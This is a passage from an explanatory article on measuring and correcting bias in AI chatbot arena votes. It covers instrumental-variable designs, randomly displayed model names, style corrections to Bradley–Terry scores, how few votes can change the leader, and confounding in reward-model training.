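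The new models also receive earlier responses as context, which can affect the votes directly. Suppose a model scores 20 rating points lower on later votes than on first votes, as some models appear to in LMArena's data. On the usual scale, which *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes, 400 points correspond to odds of about ten to one, so a 20-point drop lowers an evenly matched model's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. If the reveals raised recognition by 4 percentage points, the instrumental-variable estimate would imply that recognising the model lowers its chance of winning by more than 70 percentage points. More likely, the model does worse when it continues from other models' text, or users who keep chatting ask for different things.

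An arena could make the reveal a better instrument by withholding it after a random half of first votes. Both halves would then reach the second vote with the same kind of context, but only one would have learned the models' names. The main risk is that users who don't see the names may leave before voting again, since many people probably vote partly to find out which models they were comparing. If users in the two halves leave at different rates, those who remain are no longer comparable. Promising everyone the names at the end of the conversation might reduce this problem.

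Even if it worked, this experiment would estimate the effect of having just learned two names. That may differ from the effect of seeing a name beside the response.

### Named and anonymous modes

Arena collects votes in anonymous battles and in Side by Side mode, where users pick two models by name. The choice of mode would have a large first stage as an instrument for whether voters know the models' identities. If 20% of voters recognise the models in an anonymous battle and everyone knows them in Side by Side mode, the first stage is 0.8.

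The weakness is exchangeability, because users choose the mode and bring different prompts to each one. About a quarter of the prompts in LMArena's 2025 data concern coding. Suppose coding makes up 25% of battles but 60% of Side by Side comparisons. Suppose also that a model wins 60% of votes on coding and 50% on everything else, whether or not voters see its name. Its overall win rate is then 52.5% in battles and 56% in Side by Side mode. Dividing the 3.5-point difference by 0.8 gives an apparent name effect of 4.4 points, although the true effect is zero.

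Frauen and colleagues describe a similar problem in systems that send each query to one of several models. If harder queries go to a larger model, the logs can make that model look worse than it is. They consider it an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and other logged context is enough. In an arena, adjusting for broad categories such as coding would help, but a programmer who chooses to compare Claude and Gemini may have a different kind of coding problem from someone who enters a random battle.

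Comparing the same person's votes in both modes would remove stable differences in taste. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* points out that Arena's released votes do not identify voters, so outside researchers cannot make this comparison. Arena may be able to, but the same person may still use the two modes for different purposes.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that Arena's data reflect users' decisions to use the site and to vote. Voting in a battle reveals the models' names, but Side by Side users already know them and have less reason to vote. Those who still do may have stronger opinions about the models they chose.

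Arena could randomise which mode opens first and use that default as an instrument for the mode. This would restore exchangeability, but the exclusion restriction would still fail because Side by Side mode also lets users choose the models, so the default would change which models are compared.

### Launch publicity and leaderboard rank

Publicity around a launch may encourage people to try a model elsewhere and learn its style. Suppose a launch raises the share of arena voters who recognise the model from 20% to 25%, and that recognising it raises its chance of winning by 5 points. Recognition then adds 0.05 × 0.05, or only a quarter of a point, to the win rate. If the launch also shifts the win rate directly by half a point, the estimate is

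(0.0025 + 0.005) / 0.05 = 0.15

The direct shift has added 10 points of error to a true effect of 5 points.

A launch could easily cause a shift of half a point. If regular voters choose the model 50% of the time and newcomers choose it 60% of the time, the shift is that large once newcomers cast 5% of the votes. The mix of prompts can also change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% of the total in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Chatbot Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. If a model does 5 points better on Chinese prompts than on others, a ten-point rise in their share also produces a half-point shift.

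A company may also update the model at the time of the campaign. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which marketing, media coverage and seasonal demand make it hard to tell whether a better model increased use. It compares users of a single version who have different tasks, because an update may improve coding much more than writing. A study of publicity instead needs to keep the model fixed while exposure to the news varies. For example, a researcher could compare votes in languages whose press covered a story with votes in other languages. The coverage might still bring new voters to the site, so the exclusion restriction could still fail.

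Even without any direct effect, estimating the effect of recognition with a standard error of 2 points would take about 500,000 votes on the model before the launch and another 500,000 after it, because the instrument is so weak. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a model to be listed after as few as 1,000 votes.

A model's leaderboard rank is even less suitable, because earlier votes determine it and quality affects both those votes and the next one. A researcher could try to avoid this by comparing near-ties, in which chance largely decides which model ranks higher. Such ties may be common. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different developers lacked statistical support on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by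 test scores.

The researcher would have to leave out the votes that decided the ranks, since a model that reached first place by luck will tend to do worse afterwards. First place also brings press coverage and new users, and Arena may give leading models extra battles, which can change which models they are compared with. In an anonymous battle, the rank can influence only voters who recognise the model, so the first-stage effect would be very small.

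### Code names and public names

Companies test unreleased models on Arena under code names, and some of these models later return under their public names. The same model then has two names, as in a natural experiment, but the change of name cannot affect the first vote in a conversation because Arena hides both names until after the vote. After release, however, people can use the model elsewhere and learn to recognise it. The first stage is this rise in recognition, probably a few percentage points.

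At the same time, the model meets later opponents and different prompts, and it may not be the same model. According to the notice that Willison reproduced, after the controversy over the customised Llama 4 Maverick, Arena added a separate entry for the version Meta had released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arena's 2026 policy lets a company list a model shortly before its general release only if it confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Such cases would at least remove doubt about whether the model is the same.

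Selection before release causes a less obvious error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It argued that a company can inflate its score by testing many variants and publishing only the best. The paper is inconsistent about the simulated gain, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. Some of its researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The team also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

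Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differ. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, but this gain would disappear as new votes arrived. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. A technical note from Arena, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes variants that score well because voters prefer them from those that got lucky in a limited number of votes. Arena thinks a benchmark should help companies find the variants that voters prefer.

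A rough calculation supports Arena's position on how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 equally good variants will score on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points, and ties reduce this a little. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the spread would have to come from real differences between them. The two identical copies had fewer votes and wider margins of error, and the gap between them was only about 1.1 standard errors.

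The calculation answers only part of the complaint, because a variant may be better at pleasing arena voters without being more useful elsewhere. The researchers entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 38 points apart, about 2.2 standard errors, so the difference was probably real. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that Arena's first response did not address companies' freedom to pick the best of many variants. He wanted the leaderboard to state how many variants a company had tested and how they scored.

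Using code names as an instrument can give biased estimates when a variant is chosen for release because it scored well, since some of that score may be luck. Voters' real preference for a variant would persist under its public name, but the lucky part of its score would not. The best of 27 equally good variants, each with 3,000 votes, would score about 13 rating points too high under its code name, which raises its expected win rate against an equal opponent by nearly 2 percentage points. Its score would fall back after release, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the drop to the public name. If release raised recognition by 10 percentage points, the error in the estimated effect of recognition would be almost −20 percentage points, enough to hide a real benefit from a famous name.

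How much luck inflates the best score can depend on whether the variants make the same mistakes, as well as on how many variants there are. Related variants tend to make the same mistakes on benchmarks where they all answer the same questions. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 such variants may need no larger a correction than 5 to 19 independent ones. In an arena, variants mostly face different prompts and voters, so their luck is probably closer to independent.

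Fresh votes solve the problem for the leaderboard. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its 2026 policy, Arena applies a similar label to any model it tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. Comparing the two names would also require fresh votes under the code name, cast after the company had made its choice. Those votes rarely exist because Arena normally removes a test model after sharing the results with the company.

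Outside researchers also need to know which code name became which public model. Unreleased models have long had anonymous labels, as LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explains, so Arena or the model's developer would have to disclose the match.

### Showing names or vote counts at random

A better design is the coin flip in the imaginary arena, which decides whether each voter sees the models' names. The site would still choose both models, and it would flip the coin only after the user submitted a prompt, so the display could not affect the prompt or the choice of opponents. A researcher should use only the first vote in each conversation, because names shown during one vote may influence the next prompt.

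The first stage could be large. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in an experiment on persuasion by chatbots, 97.8% of participants who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI correctly recalled it afterwards. Arena users may pay less attention than study participants, so an arena would have to measure how many notice the names.

Asking voters which model wrote each response does this imperfectly, because some will guess. In the imaginary arena, 20% of voters know the models when names are hidden and 80% do when names are shown. Suppose 30% of the remaining voters guess at random instead of answering "don't know".

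| Answer after the vote | Names hidden | Names shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 32% | 83% |
| Wrong | 12% | 3% |
| Correct minus wrong | 20% | 80% |

Counting every correct answer as knowledge gives a first stage of 0.51 and an estimate of 0.03 / 0.51, or 5.9 points. Subtracting the wrong answers restores the first stage of 0.6 and the estimate of 5 points. The correction assumes that guesses are right half the time. It would fail if people who liked a response tended to guess that the famous company had made it, because their votes would then affect the measured signal.

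Showing model names is a weaker instrument when voters can already identify the models. If 60% knew them without seeing names and 80% knew them with names, the first stage would be 0.2 instead of 0.6, and any direct effect of the names on votes would cause three times as much error in the estimate. Seeing the names may also sway voters who were already fairly sure which models they were judging. The arena could record how confident voters are in their identifications, or report only the reduced form, which does not depend on the measure of recognition.

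The display may also change how people read. A header with two names takes up space, so less of a long response fits on the screen. An arena can remove this difference between the groups by giving the anonymous group a header of the same size with the labels "Model A" and "Model B".

Skimming is harder to prevent. Suppose showing names causes a fifth of voters to stop reading carefully, and their votes then split evenly between the responses. A famous company's model that used to win 70% of its battles would now win 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%. The researcher might conclude that the name had put voters off, when they had only become less careful. The same change would raise a weaker model's win rate from 30% to 34%. The arena should therefore include pairs in which the famous company's model is the weaker one, and compare how long voters take to decide with and without names.

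The experiment could be small by Arena's standards. Showing names in 40,000 battles between famous and little-known companies' models, with many more anonymous battles for comparison, would give the reduced-form estimate a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. Arena could exclude those votes from its rankings and lose little data, since it has collected more than 82 million votes.

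Vote counts are harder to display, because most battles involve two new responses that nobody else has seen. For repeated prompts, an arena could show the same saved pair of responses to several users and randomise whether each user sees the earlier votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated about 20% of prompts on average in the single-turn conversations it examined. But many repeated prompts may be well-known riddles, and people may rely less on a tally when the question is their own. Displaying each model's overall win rate would work with any prompt, but it could also help regular users identify the model, which would change two signals at once.

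*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes sending a prompt to two models, showing the user one of the responses at random and asking for a rating. An arena could separately randomize whether the user sees the model's name. This design would eliminate left-right placement and the visible rival, but ratings would depend on each user's own standards, and a name may matter less without a competing name beside it.

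### When the response reveals the model

People and AI systems can often recognise a model from its writing, and *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that a single text can be enough for the strongest AI models. Even when the name is hidden, a voter may therefore recognise which model wrote a response while judging its quality.

In the imaginary arena, the famous model wins 53% of battles when names are hidden, but 20% of voters still recognise it. If recognition raises its win rate among these voters by 5 points, as it does among voters who learn the name only from the display, then 1 point of the 53% comes from reputation. Randomly showing names cannot detect this effect, because these voters recognise the model whether or not its name is shown. A ranking based on anonymous votes may therefore still favour familiar companies.

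Style may also attract votes from people who don't know who wrote the response. In tests by Ansari and colleagues, AI judges favoured their own answers even when names were hidden, and showing the names weakened this preference by only about 8%. Human voters may behave differently.

Any instrument that works by changing the text of a response may violate exclusion, because voters may like the new text more or less for reasons unrelated to the company behind it. For example, a researcher might rewrite every response in a neutral style to separate identity from quality, but the rewriting could itself change how much voters like the response.

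### Random templates as an instrument for quality

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an instrument of this kind for a different purpose: to estimate how much the true quality of a response affects people's preferences, apart from surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. The instrument would be a set of randomly assigned response templates that "constrain format independently of content". The estimate is the covariance of template and preference divided by the covariance of template and quality.

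Random assignment would satisfy exchangeability, but a template that satisfies relevance may violate exclusion. A template that changes only the format does not change quality in Fokoué's sense, so the first stage is zero. One that also changes the content, for instance by forcing the model to leave out an explanation, has a nonzero first stage, but voters still see the new format and may react to it.

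Voters probably do react to formatting, which is why Arena adjusts its scores for style. *What Wins a Vote?* points out that such adjustments cannot show whether style is a bias or a sign of quality. Suppose a template raises quality by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its bullet points alone win an extra 3 percentage points of votes. The error in the estimated effect of quality is then 0.03 / 0.1, or 30 percentage points. Counting format as part of quality would remove this exclusion violation, but the estimate would then include the surface features that Fokoué wants to exclude.

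Randomizing templates would still help measure the effect of format itself, if the content stayed the same. To measure the effect of content, a researcher could keep the template fixed and randomly insert a factual error into some responses, and neither experiment would need an instrument.

### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Signal it would move | Likely first stage | Main threat | Verdict |
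| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random side | Position | 1 | Sides may not be random | Valid; no division needed |
| Random side | Attention to a response | Small | Order of reading; less attention to the opponent | Invalid |
| Evaluation order | Recognition of the model | A few points | New context; different users continue | Invalid unless the site randomises the reveal |
| Named or anonymous mode | Knowledge of names | Large | Users choose the mode, models and prompts | Invalid |
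| Launch publicity | Recognition of the model | A few points | New voters, prompts and versions | Invalid |
| Leaderboard rank | Recognition and expectations | Tiny in anonymous battles | Quality determines rank; first place brings publicity | Invalid |
| Code name, then public name | Recognition of the model | A few points | Dates, versions and selection before release | Invalid without fresh votes on an identical version |
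| Randomly displayed names | Knowledge of names | Large, unless many voters already know | Layout, skimming and partial recognition | Strongest design |
| Randomly displayed vote counts | Awareness of earlier votes | Probably large | Unusual prompts; clues to the model | Promising for repeated prompts |
| Random templates | Quality of the content | Zero if only the format changes | Voters see the format | Invalid for quality |

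## Using an estimated bias to correct votes and rankings

A platform that has estimated how much a displayed signal sways its voters can try to subtract that effect from votes it has already collected. Dev and colleagues propose this for Stack Exchange, and warn that a site relying on earlier correlational estimates would remove too little of the effects of reputation and position. Subtraction gives the right answer only if the estimate describes the voters whose votes are being corrected, the effect is similar across prompts and models, and the signal doesn't give voters legitimate information about quality.

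### Which voters and which prompts

In the imaginary arena, the right correction for battles with names is the reduced-form estimate of 3 points. Subtracting the Wald estimate of 5 points would remove too much, because that estimate applies only to voters who learned the names from the display. The 3-point correction may not suit another site, whose users might pay more attention to names or care less about the company.

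On Stack Exchange, the correction depends on which estimate the site uses. Suppose an answer on the English site has a score of +12 and its author has one gold badge, while a rival answer by an author with no badges has +8. To remove the badge's estimated effect, the site adds one to the first answer's score, divides by 2 to the power of the coefficient, then subtracts one. The corrected score is +10.4 with the OLS coefficient of 0.195, +9.0 with the combined IV coefficient of 0.382, and +6.5, below the rival, with the coefficient of 0.794 from past views alone. All three coefficients come from the same 210,338 answers, so which answer ranks first depends on the estimation method.

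The effect of gold badges was also about twice as large on English as on Math, so Dev and colleagues suggest a separate correction for each community. An AI arena may need separate corrections for different kinds of prompt. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted an economic model of demand to LMArena votes and found that complex language attracts votes in maths and coding but loses them in most requests for practical guidance. Arena noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in its search arena, and stopped correcting the default search ranking for style while it studied the difference. These results concern the text of the responses, but the effect of a displayed name could also vary with the kind of prompt.

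Suppose a company's name adds 0.4 to its models' Bradley–Terry scores on casual prompts and nothing on coding prompts, and the two kinds are equally common, so the average effect is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from the company's scores on every leaderboard roughly corrects the overall ranking, but it leaves the company's models 0.2 too low on the coding leaderboard and 0.2 too high on the casual one.

### Whether reputation is useful information

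Subtracting the effect of reputation might make a ranking worse if the site wants votes to reflect which answers are correct, because some readers can't judge an answer for themselves. Someone comparing two answers about drug interactions, for example, may have no way to check either, so an author's long record of good answers is evidence. If the site hides that record, the votes measure how convincing the text is to people who don't know the subject.

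The problem with this argument is that the vote total can count reputation far too often even when each voter uses it sensibly. Suppose an author's record justifies odds of 2 to 1 that their answer is the better of two, and a voter's own reading suggests odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the other. Combining the two gives odds of 2/1.5, or 1.33 to 1, in favour of the well-known author's answer, so the voter reasonably chooses it. If a hundred people independently read the answers the same way, they all choose it too. Their combined readings would have been overwhelming evidence for the other answer, but none of that evidence appears in the votes.

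Subtracting an average effect afterwards cannot recover the voters' own judgments, because a vote of 100 to 0 looks the same whether the voters agreed with the author's reputation or overrode their own judgment to follow it. The votes also add to the author's reputation, which influences the next vote. Dev and colleagues warn that badge systems may put newcomers at a significant disadvantage.

A site can avoid this by collecting votes without showing the signal and then adding the author's record once, with a weight it can publish and test. The case for hiding names is even stronger for AI models, because an arena is meant to test whether a new model deserves its company's reputation. People choosing a model can consider the company's record themselves when they read the ranking.

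### What one percentage point is worth

Arena publishes its scores on a scale borrowed from chess. The site originally updated ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after every game. *Chatbot Arena* explained in December 2023 that it was switching to a single Bradley–Terry fit, since most models do not change and the order of the votes should not matter. On the standard version of the scale, a model that leads another by d points wins with probability

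p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Solving for d gives

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

At a win rate of p = 0.50, the rating gap is zero. At p = 0.51 it is 400 × log₁₀(0.51/0.49), or 6.95, so near an even contest one percentage point of win rate equals about 7 rating points. The slope is 400 / (ln 10 × p(1 − p)) points per unit of p, and it grows as the contest becomes more one-sided. Going from 90% to 91% adds about 20 points to the gap. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry gap in natural logarithms by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to rating points, so the error of 0.2 on the coding leaderboard is 35 points.

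The name effect of 3 percentage points in the imaginary arena corresponds to 21 rating points. On Scale AI's leaderboard of September 2025, three models had scores of 1068.5, 1067.2 and 1065.8. The 1.3-point gap between the first two corresponds to about 0.2 percentage points in win rate, so a very small bias could reverse their order. Scale AI gave all three the same rank because their margins of error overlapped. But a bias of 21 points would have lifted any of them to within about 7 points of second place.

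If an experiment measures the name effect with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, the correction has a margin of error of about 3.5 rating points in either direction. The error is the same for every model with that name, and collecting more ordinary votes does not reduce it.

### How few votes can change the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether deleting a very small share of the votes can change which model ranks first. Nobody can try every possible set of deletions, so the method takes two models with close scores, approximates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them, and deletes the votes that contribute most. It then recalculates the scores exactly, so every reversal it reports is real, although it may miss others.

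In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In the deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses are very improbable under the Bradley–Terry model, so they have an unusual influence on the scores.

| Data | Votes or games deleted to change the leader | Share |
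| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases, and deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The basketball result shows that close contests are fragile even when they aren't decided by votes. The Chatbot Arena result means the top two models were almost exactly tied, so a bias far smaller than one percentage point could have decided which came first.

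Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged carefully designed questions. But MT-bench compares only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make it more robust. Their analysis shows that sensitivity depends on this gap.

### Correcting for length and formatting

Arena also corrects its scores for features of the text, using a method that LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced. The method adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, it is

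log-odds that the left response wins = a − b + γz

where a and b are the scores of the two models and z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, put on a common scale with the other features. Dividing by the combined length makes a difference of 20 tokens (pieces of words) matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The software estimates γ together with the scores.

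In the full version, the coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. A one-unit advantage in length would raise a model's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The regression can estimate a separate term for length because the same model writes answers of different lengths. A name that is always on display never varies, so the regression cannot separate its effect from the model's score. An arena that showed names in a random subset of battles could fit

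log-odds that A wins = a − b + N(ν_A − ν_B)

where N is 1 if the names appeared and 0 if they did not, and ν_A and ν_B are the effects of the two names. The scores a and b would then describe votes without displayed names. If each model has its own name effect, the battles with names add nothing to the estimates of a and b. They help only if several models share a company's name and the name has the same effect for all of them.

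Randomisation protects this estimate from differences in quality, but length isn't randomised. The model scores in the style regression account for each model's average quality, but the quality of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt, and a longer answer may be better because it includes a step or a useful example that the shorter one leaves out. Suppose voters don't care about length itself, but answers that are one unit longer are better by 0.25 on average. The regression then estimates γ as about 0.25. If a thorough model's answers are usually one unit longer than its rivals', the correction subtracts 0.25, or 43 rating points, from its score, even though voters preferred those answers for their quality.

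The published coefficients show how a missing variable can produce such an error. When LMSYS corrected for formatting without length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. Adding a good measure of quality might reduce the length coefficient in the same way, but no such measure exists. LMSYS acknowledged that quality may be correlated with length, as in step-by-step reasoning, and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

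In a personal analysis of 140,000 Arena votes, Liu (2026) found that the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in battles between models with similar win rates. His regression did not include model scores, so much of the 0.58 probably came from strong models writing more. The remaining 0.14 may not be the effect of length either, since two equally strong models can still give answers of different quality to a particular prompt. In close battles, his style features ranked a winning response above a losing one only 58.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so his conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become a "beauty pageant" goes too far.

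The user's request can also influence both style and vote. In 2025 Arena extended its correction to emoji and emotional tone, and found that "very negative" responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking a chatbot to insult them as a joke and voting for the one that does. A general correction for tone would wrongly treat those votes as biased.

Even a perfect estimate of γ would not settle whether Arena should remove the effect. Caoui treats tone, readability and formatting as things users value, and attributes to them 39% of the average user's gain from better models between mid-2024 and mid-2025. A ranking that removes their effect may help someone compare factual knowledge, but it no longer describes which response people prefer.

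### How confounding passes into reward models

Correcting a leaderboard leaves the underlying votes unchanged, and developers may still use them to train reward models. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this training as a causal problem. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, the vote is the outcome, and the reward model has to predict how a person would vote on a combination they never saw.

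Such predictions assume that nothing unrecorded affects both the texts and the vote. This assumption can easily fail when users write their own prompts. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other people, so they receive more technical answers, and they may also like technical answers more. A reward model trained on their votes could learn to give jargon high scores for all users. The predictions also assume overlap, meaning that the data contain enough examples of each kind of user judging each kind of text.

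To test what happens without overlap, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some people judged how helpful responses were and others judged how harmless they were. The two groups wrote different kinds of prompt. An earlier team had added artificial labels for each kind of prompt based on the other goal, so the researchers could vary how closely goal and prompt matched. When goal and prompt matched in every training example, all three reward models correctly predicted just under 55% of the votes on examples that broke the pattern, little better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of those examples. A model trained to disregard the kind of prompt did best under strong confounding, but it required data on each person's goal, which platforms usually do not record.

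A second experiment shows why a developer might not notice the problem. It used simulated preferences that depended on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions. As the correlation between these two qualities in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar test data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On test data where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

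Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not study displayed names, but names create the same difficulty. A famous company influences which phrases its models habitually use, and its name also wins those models votes. A reward model that learned to reward those phrases would also predict held-out votes from the same site well, because those voters saw the names too.

The developer could give the reward model the displayed name during training and remove it afterwards. But if the famous company's responses always carry its name, the developer cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the phrases in them. Adding votes on the same company's responses shown without names makes this possible. The effect of position is easier to separate because random placement already puts every kind of text on both sides. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that most reward models nevertheless assume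 a response has the same value on either side.

The researchers recommend assigning prompts and responses to people at random. Random assignment removes the link between people's goals and the texts they judge, but people then vote on strangers' questions and may not know what a useful answer would be.

### Preventing the bias instead

Hiding the signal before the vote avoids most of these problems, because voters must then rely on their own reading. Dev and colleagues suggest moving badges to authors' profile pages or revealing them only after a vote. They caution that it is hard to predict what voters would use instead. Some might turn to the author's reputation outside the site, and authors might find new ways to promote themselves. Hiding badges also takes useful information from the many readers who came for an answer and never vote. An arena has fewer such readers, but its regular users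 can still recognise a model by its style when names are hidden.

Delaying votes addresses the head start that early answers have. Dev and colleagues suggest that a site could block voting for a fixed period after a question appears, based on how long answers have usually taken to arrive. The site would lose the votes of people who visit during that period and don't return. It would also have no votes to sort the first answers by, at the time when the person who asked needs an answer. Once voting opened, the first votes would still influence later ones unless the site also hid the totals. In an AI battle, the equivalent is to wait until both responses are ready, which makes users wait for the slower model after the faster one has finished.

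Randomising the order stops any answer from benefiting systematically from its position. Dev and colleagues acknowledge a serious drawback on long pages. Most user-written content is uninteresting, so readers would mainly see uninteresting answers. A site could limit this problem by shuffling the page for a small share of readers and using their votes to estimate quality. The problem almost disappears with two responses side by side, since the voter can see both, although the scores may still need a position term.

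An arena can measure the bias by showing names to a random subset of voters. This leaves most votes anonymous, but the arena has to exclude the votes cast with names or model them separately. A site that already displays names can instead hide them from a random subset. If it hid them from 5% of voters and ranked answers by those votes alone, its standard errors would be about 4.5 times as large as with all the votes. To use the other 95% as well, the site would have to assume that the effect of a name is the same for many authors or answers.

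Dev and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to some votes, such as late votes, which are more exposed to herding, or votes by inexperienced users. This keeps the page unchanged for readers, but they warn that people whose votes count for less may stop voting. The remaining voters would then differ from those in the original data, and the site would have to estimate the bias again.
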